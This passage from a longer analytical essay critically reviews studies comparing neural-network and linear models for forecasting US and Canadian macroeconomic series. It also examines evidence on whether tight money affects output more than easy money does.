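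The benefit of respecification also depends on how good the fixed model is. For unemployment a year ahead, respecification cut the RMSE by about a quarter in the 1995 version but raised it by 1 per cent in the 1996 revision. The result changed mostly because the fixed model improved. Its MSE fell from 1.08 to 0.71, while the respecified model's rose from 0.62 to 0.73.

The conclusion about hidden units did not change between the versions. If anything, they did worse with the 1995 data in levels, where they raised the MSE of one-year-ahead forecasts of industrial production from 38 to 57. The professional forecasters' MSE was 18.

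### Direction of change

Networks gave the best forecasts of direction in three of the 18 cases, all a year ahead: the bond yield, inventories and net exports. (The summary table in the 1996 revision lists five, but the detailed results support only three.)

Two of these wins mean little. For inventories, the network was wrong in 14 of 45 quarters and the respecified linear model in 15. For the bond yield, the network was wrong in 22, about as often as a coin toss. The gap was wide for net exports, where the network was wrong in 20 quarters and the respecified linear model in 29. But the linear model did worse than a coin toss, and neither of the study's two tests could distinguish the network's record from guessing.

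### Why the Schwarz criterion was a poor guide

If the Schwarz criterion reliably picked the model that would forecast best, researchers could skip the slow work of simulating forecasts quarter by quarter. Swanson and White tested this and found that it did not. The networks always had the best average value of the criterion, since a hidden unit stays in only if it improves it, but they rarely forecast best. The bond yield a year ahead is the starkest case:

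| Model | Average Schwarz criterion | MSE of the forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Network | −0.62 | 2.61 |
| Respecified linear | −0.07 | 2.75 |
| Fixed linear | 0.43 | 2.51 |
| No change | 0.57 | 1.81 |

The no-change forecast had the worst value of the criterion but was the most accurate. The network's advantage over the fixed linear model on the criterion was equivalent to a 65 per cent lower squared error within the sample, even after the penalty, but the MSE of its forecasts was 4 per cent higher.

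One likely reason is that the penalty depends on the number of weights in the final model, not on how many alternatives the search covered. With 15 candidate predictors for every hidden unit, some combination will probably fit the noise in 76 quarters well enough to be selected despite the penalty.

Another reason is probably that year-ahead errors overlap, so 76 of them contain much less information than 76 independent errors would, and the penalty is too weak. This would explain why hidden units were so much more common in year-ahead forecasts. It also fits the series that used them most. The bond yield, net exports and unemployment all enter in levels and tend to drift slowly, and a hidden unit can easily match one slow swing that never recurs in the same form.

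The criterion can still be useful elsewhere. *On the Selection of Forecasting Models* shows that, under suitable conditions, information criteria like this one find the best of the candidate models as the sample grows, whereas choosing by simulated forecasts can favour models with too many weights. Both methods can choose the wrong model if the economy changes in a way the models do not allow for. Swanson and Zeng (2001), in *Choosing among competing econometric forecasts*, got good results using the criterion to decide which forecasts to combine. In most of their simulations, a simple average of all the forecasts beat this method less than a quarter of the time.

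### Interest rates and flexible specifications

Swanson and White (1995), in *A Model-Selection Approach to Assessing the Information in the Term Structure*, had already used the same kind of network to test whether forward rates, the rates that today's prices imply for a later month, help to predict US Treasury bill rates. Swanson and Franses (1997), in *Nonlinear Econometric Modelling*, summarize the results. The model with the lowest MSE included forward rates at four of the five horizons, the model with the best directional forecasts included them at all five, and the model with the highest trading profits included them at three.

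Networks did better here than in the macroeconomic study, often giving the best forecasts of direction. But they occasionally produced wild forecasts, which Swanson and White had to filter out. The Schwarz criterion was again a poor guide to which models would forecast well. Shorter estimation windows often did best for direction and profits, which suggests that the relationships were changing.

In their other 1997 article, *Forecasting Economic Time-Series Using Flexible Versus Fixed Specification*, Swanson and White returned to the nine series and concentrated on respecification. They found that flexible models, both linear and nonlinear, were a useful alternative for some of the series, particularly beyond one quarter ahead. They suggest that the economy evolves slowly and that a fixed model cannot easily keep up. This seems hard to reconcile with the success of the longest windows for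 these series, though both could be true if the change is slow enough. The explanation also applies to only some of the series. In the 1996 results, respecification produced large year-ahead gains only for consumption and net exports.

A network that forecasts worse than a linear model can still be useful in combination with it. Swanson and Zeng also used nine US series, and found that for some of them a combination of network and linear forecasts was more accurate than either alone. The network's hidden units may have captured a real nonlinear relationship that the linear model missed. But combining forecasts often reduces error even without nonlinearity, because some of the errors cancel out, so this is weak evidence of nonlinearity.

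Swanson and Franses also describe simulations by Franses and Van Homelen in which networks forecast better than simple linear models when the average itself followed a nonlinear pattern, but not when only the size of the random shocks varied predictably. Franses and Van Homelen therefore recommend using a network's forecasts to check for nonlinearity. With real data, though, this works only if the linear model has had the same chance as the network to update its predictors. Otherwise a result like the one for consumption would count as evidence of nonlinearity.

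### Citations as support for networks

Other researchers nevertheless cited this work in favour of nonlinear models. Moody, for example, listed Swanson and White's 1995 work among studies suggesting that nonlinearity can improve macroeconomic forecasts in some cases. That wording is defensible, given the result for net exports, but it doesn't indicate how rare such cases were.

A reader who saw only the abstract of the 1995 version could easily credit neural networks with gains that came from linear regressions. The abstract introduces "adaptive prediction models" as another name for artificial neural networks (ANNs) and then reports that adaptive models often outperform the alternatives. In the tables, Swanson and White also labelled the respecified linear regression "ANN Model II", although it had no hidden units.

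Swanson and Franses were more careful, noting that the study gave little support for relying on networks alone. Swanson and White's 1997 abstract is also clearer. It says that respecified linear models often did best, outperforming nonlinear networks, among others.

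## Tkacz and Hu: Canadian output growth from interest rates and money

Swanson and White's networks had little chance of detecting an effect of tight money because their nine series included only one interest rate, a corporate bond yield. Tkacz and Hu, of the Bank of Canada, noted this gap and built their forecasts mainly from interest rates and money growth. They gave each network the same predictors as a linear model, so extra information cannot explain any difference between the two.

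### Predictors and models

The data are quarterly and run from 1968 to the first quarter of 1998. Tkacz and Hu forecast the growth of real GDP over the next quarter, at an annual rate, and over the next four quarters. They started with linear regressions and tried the yield spread, the real interest rate on 90-day commercial paper, the real long-term bond rate, Toronto share prices and two measures of the money supply. M1 is the narrow measure, mostly cash and chequing deposits, and M2 is a broader one that adds savings deposits. After a long search they kept five regressions for each horizon. The most accurate one for annual growth, fitted to the whole period, was

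growth over four quarters = 2.80 + 0.79 × spread − 0.29 × real 90-day rate + 0.17 × growth of real M2

with all three predictors measured a year earlier. It explains 54 per cent of the variation in growth, compared with 35 per cent for the spread alone.

Each network took its predictors from one of these ten regressions. It had a single hidden layer with two units and no direct links from inputs to output, and the final sum went through another curved function. Adding a third hidden unit sometimes made the forecasts worse, and adding a second hidden layer made no significant difference.

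The test runs from 1985 to early 1998, which gives 52 forecasts of quarterly growth and 49 of annual growth. The linear models had the advantage of fresher data, because Tkacz and Hu refitted them every quarter. They trained one version of each network, which they called static, on data up to the first quarter of 1985 and never updated it. Since training was slow, they refitted the other version only once every four quarters for quarterly growth and every seven quarters for annual growth.

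### Results at one and four quarters

The table gives each linear model's RMSE in percentage points, followed by the relative RMSE of the two networks that used the same predictors.

| Horizon | Predictors | Linear RMSE | Static network | Refitted network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | Spread | 2.925 | 1.09 | 0.95 |
| 1 quarter | M1 growth over one quarter | 3.088 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| 1 quarter | M1 growth over four quarters | 2.966 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
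| 1 quarter | Spread, 90-day rate | 2.611 | 1.01 | 0.94 |
| 1 quarter | 90-day rate, M1 growth over four quarters | 2.691 | 1.02 | 0.98 |
| 4 quarters | Spread | 2.459 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| 4 quarters | Spread, past GDP growth | 2.420 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| 4 quarters | Spread, M2 growth | 2.214 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| 4 quarters | Spread, 90-day rate | 2.042 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| 4 quarters | Spread, 90-day rate, M2 growth | 1.899 | 0.85 | 0.83 |

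One quarter ahead, the static networks did slightly worse than the linear models in four of the five cases. The refitted networks did better in all five, typically by a little over 5 per cent. Tkacz and Hu thought none of these forecasts was good enough for policy, because the errors were typically around 2.5 percentage points or more.

The large gains came at the four-quarter horizon. With the two best sets of predictors, refitted networks cut the RMSE by 19.4 per cent (from 2.042 to 1.645) and 17.1 per cent (from 1.899 to 1.575). With the other three sets, the gain ranged from 5 to 15 per cent. For the two best sets, the average absolute error fell even more than the RMSE, by 25 and 20 per cent. This suggests that the networks improved many forecasts a little and did not just avoid a few large misses.

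The refitted networks were no better than the linear models at forecasting the direction of change in annual growth. With three sets of predictors, both got the same share of directions wrong, and with the two best sets, the networks got one or two more of the 49 directions wrong. One quarter ahead, the networks got between one and three more of the 52 directions right than the linear models did.

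The choice of predictors mattered about as much as the choice of model. Adding the 90-day rate to the regression on the spread cut its RMSE by 17 per cent, to 2.042, below the 2.097 of the refitted network that used only the spread. Gonzalez describes a similar result from Church and Curram's study of British consumer spending. Their networks forecast no better than linear models with the same predictors, and Church and Curram concluded that accuracy depended mainly on the choice of predictors.

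The linear models were also fairly easy to beat at this horizon. Theil's U in this study is the RMSE divided by the root mean square of actual growth, so the published figures imply a root mean square of about 3.0. Canadian output grew by a little over 2 per cent a year on average in the test period, so the standard deviation was roughly 1.8 to 2.0 points. A forecaster who knew that average in advance and predicted it every quarter would therefore have had an RMSE of 1.8 to 2.0, about as good as the two best linear models. Only the two best of the five networks did better, which suggests that accuracy depended heavily on getting the average level of growth right.

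### Why a network can lose to the linear model it contains

Tkacz and Hu's argument that a network should do at least as well as the linear model nested within it holds only for the training data. Gonzalez noted that a network can still do worse than the linear model if the search for weights is poor or the network overfits. The loss of accuracy from overfitting can be estimated.

For a linear regression with p weights and n observations, the average squared error is roughly

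on the training data: σ² × (1 − p/n)

on new data: σ² × (1 + p/n)

where σ² is the variance of the part of growth that no model can predict. The formulas assume that the model can represent the true relationship, and they also hold approximately for a fully trained network. A weight that captures nothing real therefore improves the fit to the training data but makes forecasts of new data worse.

With two predictors, the static networks had 9 weights and the regressions had 3. The static training sample had about 69 quarters. If the true relationship were linear with error variance σ², the network's mean squared error would be 0.87σ² on the training data and the regression's 0.96σ², so the network would seem better. On new data the figures would be 1.13σ² and 1.04σ², and the network's RMSE would be about 4 per cent higher. The network forecasts better only if its hidden units capture enough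 real nonlinearity to offset this disadvantage. Stopping the training early reduces the disadvantage, and overlapping annual growth rates increase it.

The static networks' losses at one quarter probably came more from outdated weights than from a lack of nonlinearity, because these networks had older data than the linear models and refitting turned all four losses into gains. Still, the losses are about the size one would expect if there were little nonlinearity to find. Swanson and White's forecasts of real GNP are a cleaner example of that problem, since the linear model and the network had equally recent data and the hidden units still raised the RMSE by 20 per cent.

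### The fitted curve

To see what a network had learned, Tkacz and Hu took the one whose only predictor was the yield spread and plotted its forecast of annual growth against the spread a year earlier. With data up to 1985, the forecast rises steeply as the spread goes from very negative to zero, and more gently above zero. With data up to 1998, the slope is even steeper for negative spreads and even flatter for positive ones.

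A negative spread often occurs when a central bank tightens policy, and a large positive one often occurs when money is easy. Tkacz and Hu therefore took the bend as a sign that tight money has a stronger effect than easy money, as Milton Friedman had argued in 1968. They thought this asymmetry was the likely source of the networks' gains.

The bend also appears in US inflation data. In *Non-Parametric and Neural Network Models of Inflation Changes*, Tkacz used two kinds of nonlinear model to predict changes in inflation from the yield spread, and found that the relationship was strongest when the spread was negative and almost absent when it was positive. This makes the Canadian curve less likely to be specific to one network, although inflation may respond to interest rates differently than output does.

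However, other networks had larger gains than the plotted one. Its static version, which produced the curve for data up to 1985, had an RMSE only 5 per cent lower than the linear model's. Adding the 90-day rate raised its gain to 16 per cent, but Tkacz and Hu did not plot a curve for that network. The extra gain could come from a nonlinear effect of the 90-day rate or from an interaction between the two predictors, for example if the spread matters more when real interest rates are high. Neither would necessarily involve a difference between rises and falls.

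The form of the network may also have contributed to the bend, because its last curved function puts a ceiling on the forecast, which tends to flatten the curve near the highest growth rates in the training data. Tkacz and Hu did not test whether the difference between the slopes on the two sides of the bend was statistically significant.

### Booms and the years after 1991

Tkacz and Hu compared the linear and network forecasts over time, using the three-predictor models. The linear forecasts were usually higher than the network's at peaks in growth, but the two were almost the same in troughs. From 1991 on, the linear model often overpredicted growth by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. Tkacz and Hu considered this mild evidence of asymmetry.

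The networks' advantage over the linear model was almost entirely in booms. The case that asymmetry explains the gains would be stronger if the networks had also forecast slumps better. A straight line fitted to a curve like theirs runs above the curve at both ends, so the linear model should have forecast too much growth after very negative spreads as well as after very positive ones. Other predictors could have hidden a difference in the slumps, but the comparison offers no direct support for the idea that tight money is especially powerful.

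A rough calculation suggests that the overprediction after 1991 could matter a lot or a little, depending on its average size. If the three-predictor linear model forecast growth 1 point too high on average in the 29 quarters from 1991 on, removing this bias would lower its MSE for all 49 quarters from 3.61 to about 3.01, a reduction of 29/49, or 0.59. The RMSE would fall by 9 per cent, about half the network's gain of 17 per cent. If the average bias was only half a point, removing it would lower the RMSE by 2 per cent.

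Such a bias could arise without any asymmetry if average growth fell in the 1990s. Suppose, as a simplified example, that annual growth equals 3 plus the spread until 1990 and 1.5 plus the spread afterwards, so the relationship is a straight line with the same slope in both periods. Suppose also that spreads of −2 and 0 occur only in the first period, while spreads of +2 occur equally often in both.

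| Yield spread | Growth before 1990 | Growth after 1990 | Average growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1.0 | – | 1.0 |
| 0 | 3.0 | – | 3.0 |
| +2 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 4.25 |

A network trained on both periods would fit a curve in which growth falls by 2 points when the spread moves from 0 to −2 but rises by only 1.25 points when it moves from 0 to +2. This curve bends like the Canadian one, even though within each period a rise and an equal fall in the spread change growth by the same amount.

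Delâge and Fillion (2000) found roughly this pattern in Canadian spreads when they investigated why the spread had become a worse predictor, in *L'écart à terme comme indicateur de l'activité économique*. They fitted a linear model of quarterly growth on past growth and past spreads to data from 1973 to 1991, then forecast each quarter from 1992 to 1998. The spread was generally positive in those later years and averaged more than 2 points. The model predicted average growth of 6.5 per cent a year, but actual growth was 2.7 per cent.

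Delâge and Fillion tested several explanations, including asymmetry and a risk premium on Canadian bonds. To test for asymmetry, they gave separate weights to spreads above and below the average. The risk premium is the extra return that investors demanded on long-term Canadian bonds because of the country's public debt. It raises the long-term interest rate and so widens the spread without any easing of monetary policy. Delâge and Fillion estimated the premium from the ratio of public debt to GDP and subtracted it from the spread. They estimated that the premium rose by 1.5 to 2 percentage points in the early 1990s and peaked at about 3 points in late 1993.

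| Model | Average overprediction, 1992–98 | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Spread, with asymmetry | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| Spread minus risk premium | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| Spread minus risk premium, with asymmetry | 1.4 | 2.2 |

Allowing for asymmetry removed about a seventh of the overprediction, while subtracting the risk premium removed more than three quarters. A third explanation, that investors still expected higher inflation in the long run, made little difference because the gap between long-run and short-run expectations averaged only about half a percentage point.

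These results may also explain why the bend in the Canadian curve sharpened with later data. In Delâge and Fillion's model for 1973 to 1991, below-average spreads had about twice the effect of above-average ones, though the difference could easily be due to chance. When they added data up to 1996, the effect of above-average spreads disappeared. If they subtracted the risk premium first, adding the later data did not shrink that effect. So the extra flattening probably came largely from the premium.

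Delâge and Fillion's results do not rule out asymmetry, though. After they subtracted the risk premium, below-average spreads had a significantly larger effect than above-average ones in both periods. But allowing for this difference made the forecasts for 1992 to 1998 slightly worse. The risk premium does not fully explain the overprediction either. They proposed the correction after the overprediction had occurred, and their corrected forecasts for 1997 and 1998 were still about 1 point too high.

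Financial predictors often stop working well. Stock and Watson (2003), in *Forecasting Output and Inflation*, examined asset prices as predictors in seven OECD countries from 1959 to 1999. They found that how well a series had predicted output or inflation was largely unrelated to how well it did later.

The static networks provide the best evidence against attributing the gains entirely to the 1990s. Tkacz and Hu fixed these networks' weights in 1985, so the later slowdown could not have influenced them. Yet the best two had RMSEs 15 and 16 per cent below those of linear models that were refitted every quarter. The networks may have captured a real nonlinearity in the earlier data. Their advantage may also have been luck, since a curve that flattens at high spreads will forecast well whenever growth is unusually low for such spreads, whatever the cause.

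For the network that used only the spread, about two thirds of the gain appeared only after refitting. This makes changes in the 1990s the more likely explanation for its gain, though not necessarily for the gains of the two best networks. A linear model with the risk premium removed, or one whose constant could change over time, would have been a more informative benchmark. Tkacz and Hu thought networks might forecast better when there are structural breaks, which are lasting changes in the relationship between variables. If this explains the networks' advantage, a linear model that allowed for the break might have done just as well.

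### Tuning and statistical significance

The test period is short for a claim about how output responds to monetary policy. The 49 forecasts of annual growth overlap and cover only about 12 separate years, or one and a half business cycles. Canada had only one recession in this period, in the early 1990s, so there was little opportunity to compare forecasts after tight monetary policy.

A more serious problem is that Tkacz and Hu may have used the test period to tune the networks. They had to decide how closely each network should fit its training data before training stopped. They say in a footnote that they searched for the best criteria, but not how they judged them. They also chose two hidden units partly because this gave adequate forecasts. They had no validation sample, so they probably compared settings by how well the networks forecast the test period, 1985 to 1998.

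Even a modest search of this kind can produce an apparent gain. Suppose ten versions of a network are equally good, but their RMSEs in the test period vary by chance with a standard deviation of 5 per cent. On average, the best of the ten will look about 8 per cent better than a typical version. Tkacz and Hu also searched for good linear models, which offsets some of this advantage. But they searched over predictors, and each network used the same predictors as the linear model it was compared with. Only for the networks could they also choose the stopping criteria and number of units.

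In the abstract of their 1999 paper, Tkacz and Hu call the gain at four quarters statistically significant, but the paper's tables contain only error measures and confusion rates, with no significance test. Gonzalez cites an April 1999 version in which the networks' gains were generally significant on various tests.

The final version, Tkacz (2001), *Neural network forecasting of Canadian GDP growth*, reports that neural networks forecast annual growth with significantly lower errors than linear models and models using only past growth. The gains for quarterly growth were less notable. According to the abstract, the networks also could not beat a forecast of no change, which seems from the wording to refer to quarterly growth. If it also applied to annual growth, beating the linear models would mean much less.

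The article cites two tests of forecast accuracy, the Diebold–Mariano test and an older one by Ashley, Granger and Schmalensee. These tests do not normally account for a researcher trying several versions of a network and reporting the best. If Tkacz tuned the networks on the test period, the results would look more significant than they should.

### The Department of Finance regression

Gonzalez chose his network without using the test period. He compared it with a regression that Robert Lamy had developed at Canada's Department of Finance to forecast quarterly GDP growth. Lamy's regression explained 82 per cent of the variation in growth from 1978 to mid-1998, which made it a stronger benchmark than the Bank of Canada regressions. The network's mean squared error was 40 per cent lower than the regression's, but the gap could easily be due to chance.

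Lamy's regression uses an index of leading indicators, employment growth in the current and previous quarters, consumer confidence, the change in the real long-term interest rate nine quarters earlier, and the change in the federal budget balance. Four dummy variables each remove the effect of one unusual quarter. Consumer confidence and current-quarter employment growth come from the same quarter as the output growth being predicted, so a forecaster would have to wait for those figures or predict them separately. Using same-quarter data helped both models equally.

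The network had the same ten inputs as the regression, plus two hidden units and direct links, which gave it 35 weights compared with the regression's 11. Gonzalez trained it on 62 quarters, from 1978 to mid-1993, starting from 800 different sets of random weights. The next ten quarters, up to the end of 1995, served as a validation sample for early stopping and for choosing among the 800 networks. The process took about 25 hours on a personal computer of the time. The test covered the ten quarters from early 1996 to mid-1998.

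Gonzalez attributed any difference between the two models to how he estimated them, since they had the same predictors and training sample. But the network also gained some information from the validation sample, which covered the ten quarters just before the test, while he fitted the regression only to data up to mid-1993. Refitting the regression with data up to the end of 1995 would have made the comparison fairer.

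Fourteen tests compared the accuracy of the neural network and the linear model, seven on the training data and seven on the test quarters. Five showed a significant difference at the 10 per cent level, all on the training data. Since the network had three times as many weights as the linear model, it would probably have fitted those data better even if the true relationship were linear.

Gonzalez also examined how the network's forecast changed when he varied one predictor and held the others at their averages. The forecast responded almost linearly to consumer confidence but clearly nonlinearly to the real long-term interest rate. A rise or fall in the rate of less than about 1 percentage point had almost no effect on forecast growth, while larger rises lowered it and larger falls raised it. Gonzalez suggests that households and companies may not change their plans until interest rates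 move by a significant amount.

In Tkacz and Hu's curve, the effect depends on whether the spread is positive or negative, whereas in Gonzalez's it depends mainly on whether the change in the interest rate is large or small. The two studies used different interest-rate variables, so both patterns could be real. But Gonzalez's model has 35 weights fitted to 62 observations, so the flat stretch in its curve could also result from overfitting.

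## Is the link between money, interest rates and output asymmetric?

According to Tkacz and Hu, Friedman argued in 1968 that tightening monetary policy slows output more than an equal easing raises it. If he was right, a linear model that forecasts output from interest rates cannot capture this difference, and a network could do better. But to explain a 17 or 19 per cent gain, the asymmetry would have to be large and involve the variables that the network uses.

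### Why tight money might have a larger effect

One explanation concerns credit. When money is tight, banks may turn away firms that are willing to borrow at the going rate, and those firms then have to cut investment. When money is easy, firms don't have to borrow, and one with too few customers has little reason to build a factory just because loans are cheap. *Are the Effects of Monetary Policy Asymmetric?* (Barnichon, Matthes and Sablik, 2017), a brief from the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, lists this kind of behaviour by lenders and borrowers first among possible causes. Expectations may add to the effect, an idea associated with *Asymmetric effects of monetary policy* (Morgan, 1993). If households and firms are gloomy in a recession, lower interest rates may do little to revive their spending.

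Another explanation is that prices fall less readily than they rise. Ball and Mankiw (1994), in *Asymmetric Price Adjustment*, show how this can happen when there is inflation and changing a price is costly. If inflation is 3 per cent a year, a firm whose price is 3 per cent too high can wait a year for inflation to correct it, but a price that is 3 per cent too low will be about 6 per cent too low by then. Firms therefore raise prices when demand is strong, so output rises little, but leave prices alone and sell less when demand is weak.

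This mechanism weakens as inflation falls, so it does not explain the Canadian results well. Canadian inflation was mostly below 2 per cent after 1991, yet the bend in Tkacz and Hu's curve became sharper when they added data from the 1990s.

### Sign, size and state

Friedman's claim is about the sign of a policy change. The effect could also depend on its size, so that a two-point rise in interest rates does not have exactly twice the effect of a one-point rise. Or it could depend on the state of the economy, so that the same change in rates has a larger effect in a recession than in a boom.

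The Canadian curve only partly matches Friedman's claim, because it relates growth to the level of the yield spread. Suppose a one-point change in the spread changes growth by 1.6 points when the spread is below zero and by 0.4 points when it is above. Starting from zero, a one-point fall in the spread lowers growth by 1.6 points and a one-point rise adds only 0.4, as Friedman would expect. But if a central bank eases policy and moves the spread from −2 to −1, growth rises by 1.6 points. On this curve, easing has a weak effect only when the spread is already positive, which means that money is already easy.

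### Tests with policy surprises

Cover (1992), in *Asymmetric Effects of Positive and Negative Money-Supply Shocks*, tested for sign asymmetry in postwar quarterly US data. The method uses two equations. One predicts money growth, and its errors serve as the surprises, or shocks. The other explains output growth, with separate weights for the two kinds of shock:

output growth = other terms + b₁ × positive shock + b₂ × negative shock

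If the relationship is linear, b₁ equals b₂. Cover's results were consistent with the extreme case in which only negative shocks affect output. This held whether or not expected money growth was allowed to affect output.

Cover also concluded that the Federal Reserve could raise average growth by making money growth less erratic. If only negative money shocks affect output, positive ones cannot offset them. With normally distributed shocks that have a standard deviation of 1 point, the negative part averages −0.4 points, so the shocks lower average output growth by 0.4 × b₂. Halving the standard deviation would halve this loss.

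Tkacz and Hu report that Morgan, and Rhee and Rich (1995), also found that easing had a smaller effect than tightening in the United States. Ammer and Brunner (1995), at the Federal Reserve, tested whether the effect of a monetary shock depends more on its direction or on the phase of the business cycle. Models that distinguished tightening from easing fitted the data better than models that distinguished recessions from expansions, and shocks had about the same effect in both phases. Tightening had a much larger effect than easing, although this result depended somewhat on the specification. They took the results as weak evidence for sticky wages and prices and strong evidence against credit rationing.

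Karras and Stokes (1999), in *Why are the effects of money-supply shocks asymmetric?*, generalized Cover's method to separate the price explanation from the string explanation. Prices can help tell them apart. Under the price explanation, firms respond to easy money by charging more, so a positive shock should raise prices a lot and output a little. Under the string explanation, nobody wants to borrow, so a positive shock should raise neither by much.

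Results also depend on how researchers measure policy. In *Asymmetric effects of monetary policy in the United States*, Ravn and Sola (2004) tested for asymmetry by sign and size together. With M1, they could not reject symmetry. With the federal funds rate, which is closer to how the Federal Reserve conducts policy, only small negative shocks affected output. They relate this to the cost of changing prices: firms keep prices fixed after a small shock, so output adjusts, but find it worthwhile to change them after a large one. Gonzalez's network for Canada had nearly the opposite pattern, responding clearly only to large changes.

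The Richmond Fed brief describes the results of earlier tests as somewhat mixed but presents new evidence for Friedman's view. In the new evidence, surprise tightening raised US unemployment more than surprise easing lowered it.

The evidence for sign asymmetry in the United States is reasonable, but the asymmetry may not help forecasters much. These tests are designed to isolate policy surprises, whereas a network like Tkacz and Hu's uses the interest rate itself, which also moves when the central bank responds to the economy. If surprises cause only a small part of the variation in output, even a complete asymmetry in their effects will barely change the RMSE.

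### Tests on the yield spread

Tkacz also worked on a test that is much closer to the forecasting problem. Galbraith and Tkacz, in *Testing for Asymmetry in the Link Between the Yield Spread and Output*, looked for a bend in the relationship between the spread and quarterly growth in each of the G7 countries. In simplified form, their equation is

growth = a + b × spread + d × spread × I + other terms

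where I equals 1 if the spread is at or below some threshold and 0 if it is above. The slope is b above the threshold and b + d below it. The spread is an average over the previous three quarters, and the other terms are past growth and changes in government spending. If the relationship is linear, d is zero.

Most earlier tests had set the threshold at zero. Galbraith and Tkacz instead estimated it from the data, which makes a standard significance test invalid. A test at the 5 per cent level wrongly rejects a linear relationship one time in 20. Trying ten thresholds and keeping the best result raises that error rate, up to 40 per cent if the ten tests are independent. Galbraith and Tkacz therefore calculated the test statistic for every threshold in the middle 70 per cent of the observed spreads and took the largest. They then ran 1,000 simulations to find how large this maximum tends to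 be when there is no threshold, a method developed by the econometrician Bruce Hansen.

The table gives the t-statistic for the spread in the linear model and the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no threshold. The last column shows how that probability varied across four definitions of the spread.

| Country | t-statistic of spread | Probability, main version | Range over four definitions |
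|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 5.26 | 0.01 | 0.01–0.03 |
| United States | 4.49 | 0.03 | 0.02–0.09 |
| West Germany | 2.95 | 0.31 | 0.31–0.53 |
| United Kingdom | 2.18 | 0.17 | 0.09–0.18 |
| Italy | 1.92 | 0.16 | 0.15–0.29 |
| France | 1.91 | 0.41 | 0.25–0.52 |
| Japan | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.16–0.97 |

The evidence for a bend in the link between the spread and growth is strong only in Canada and the United States. The spread also predicts growth best in these countries, so the test may have lacked the power to detect a bend elsewhere. Galbraith and Tkacz also suggest that the difference could be real, because easing outside the United States tends to weaken the currency and help exporters, which could make up for a declining effect of low interest rates. Canada might resemble the United States because US policy constrains Canadian policy.

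The Canadian result supports Tkacz and Hu in one respect. Below the threshold, an extra point of spread adds 0.47 percentage points to quarterly growth, compared with 0.12 above it. The figures for the United States are 0.27 and 0.07, so in both countries the effect is almost four times as large below the threshold.

But the thresholds don't separate negative spreads from positive ones. They are +1.44 points in Canada and +1.95 in the United States, and other definitions of the spread put them between 1.4 and 2.2. Spreads of −1 and +1 are both below the Canadian threshold, so the first lowers growth by as much as the second raises it. The estimates suggest that very easy money has a weak additional effect. In their survey *Can the Term Spread Predict Output Growth and Recessions?*, Wheelock and Wohar (2009) describe the spread in this study as most informative when it is negative, which doesn't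 match these thresholds.

The equations also don't require the two lines to meet at the threshold. In Canada, predicted growth is 0.5 points a quarter lower just above a spread of 1.44 than just below it, and the spread would have to reach 5.5 points before predicted growth returned to its level just below the threshold. Galbraith and Tkacz disregard this jump when they interpret the results. The jump is hard to believe as a description of monetary policy, but it could easily arise if growth was low for some other reason in a group of years with high spreads. Canada in the early 1990s is an obvious candidate, because of the risk premium that Delâge and Fillion found.

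Venetis, Paya and Peel (2003), in *Re-examination of the predictability of economic activity using the yield spread*, used models in which the link between the spread and growth changes gradually or switches between regimes. According to Wheelock and Wohar, they found threshold effects in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom, with a stronger link when past spreads were below a positive threshold. This matches Galbraith and Tkacz's finding on where the link changes. They also found that the spread had become less useful in recent years.

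That decline suggests another explanation for the bend. Several studies in the survey find that the US relationship weakened in the mid-1980s, and one dates the break to September 1983. *The Predictive Power of the Yield Curve across Countries and Time* (Chinn and Kucko, 2010) also reports a deterioration, though European models held up better on recent data. As in the earlier Canadian example, such a break can look like a bend if high spreads are more common after it.

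Researchers can test for this directly. Kock and Teräsvirta describe a family of models whose weights shift gradually as some chosen variable rises. Using the spread as that variable allows for a bend in the relationship, while using calendar time gives a linear model whose weights change over the years. Tkacz and Hu could have fitted both versions to the Canadian data to see which described it better, but they fitted neither.

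### From a rejected straight line to a better forecast

Galbraith and Tkacz tested for one particular kind of nonlinearity. More general tests add squares, cubes and products of the predictors to the regression and check whether they jointly improve the fit. With three predictors this means 16 extra terms, which is a lot for 120 quarters of data. A rejection of linearity doesn't show that the relationship is asymmetric, since outliers or a structural break can also cause one.

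Even a strong rejection can correspond to a small gain in accuracy. When a researcher adds one term to a regression, the squared error in the sample falls by the fraction

t² / (t² + degrees of freedom)

where t is the t-statistic of the new term. For Canada, the threshold term has a t-statistic of 3.60 with 157 degrees of freedom, so it removes 7.6 per cent of the squared error and lowers the RMSE by 3.9 per cent. For the United States, with a t-statistic of 2.63, the RMSE falls by 2.0 per cent. Forecasts would probably gain less, because these figures come from the data used to choose the threshold. The Canadian figure is close to the gains of Tkacz and Hu's refitted networks one quarter ahead, but far below their best gains at four quarters. Annual growth is less noisy, so the same bend would matter more there, though it is not clear that it would matter four or five times as much.

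A forecaster also has to estimate the nonlinear relationship. Kock and Teräsvirta describe a simulation by Lundbergh and Teräsvirta that shows how much this can worsen forecasts. The simulation produced a million observations from a nonlinear model whose values stay near −1.9 or +1.9 and occasionally move from one to the other. Lundbergh and Teräsvirta picked out the 6,282 moments of rapid movement, when knowing the true model should help most. For each, they used the previous 1,000 observations to fit the right kind of nonlinear model and a simple linear model of changes, then forecast the next 20 observations with both.

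The nonlinear model forecast better than the linear one when it used its true weights. With estimated weights, it lost this advantage beyond 13 steps ahead, even though it had the correct form and over eight times as many observations as were used in the Canadian study. The linear model had the wrong form but adapted quickly to a new level because it worked with changes.

Some direct comparisons of forecasts from the spread favour nonlinear models. Wheelock and Wohar's survey includes Duarte, Venetis and Paya's (2005) study of the euro area and the United States, in which a threshold model beat a linear one in forecasts a year ahead. But the nonlinearity depended on time and past growth, so it is evidence for state asymmetry or a changing relationship. The survey also lists Shaaf (2000), in which a neural network forecast US growth from the spread more accurately than linear models did.

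### How much a linear model would have to miss

It is possible to work out how strong the asymmetry must be to explain Tkacz and Hu's results. Let actual growth be the true curve plus unpredictable noise. The linear forecast differs from the curve by an amount m, which varies from quarter to quarter. If the noise is unrelated to m, then

MSE of the linear model = variance of noise + average of m²

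A network that had learned the true curve perfectly would have an MSE equal to the variance of the noise. The two MSEs therefore differ by the average of m².

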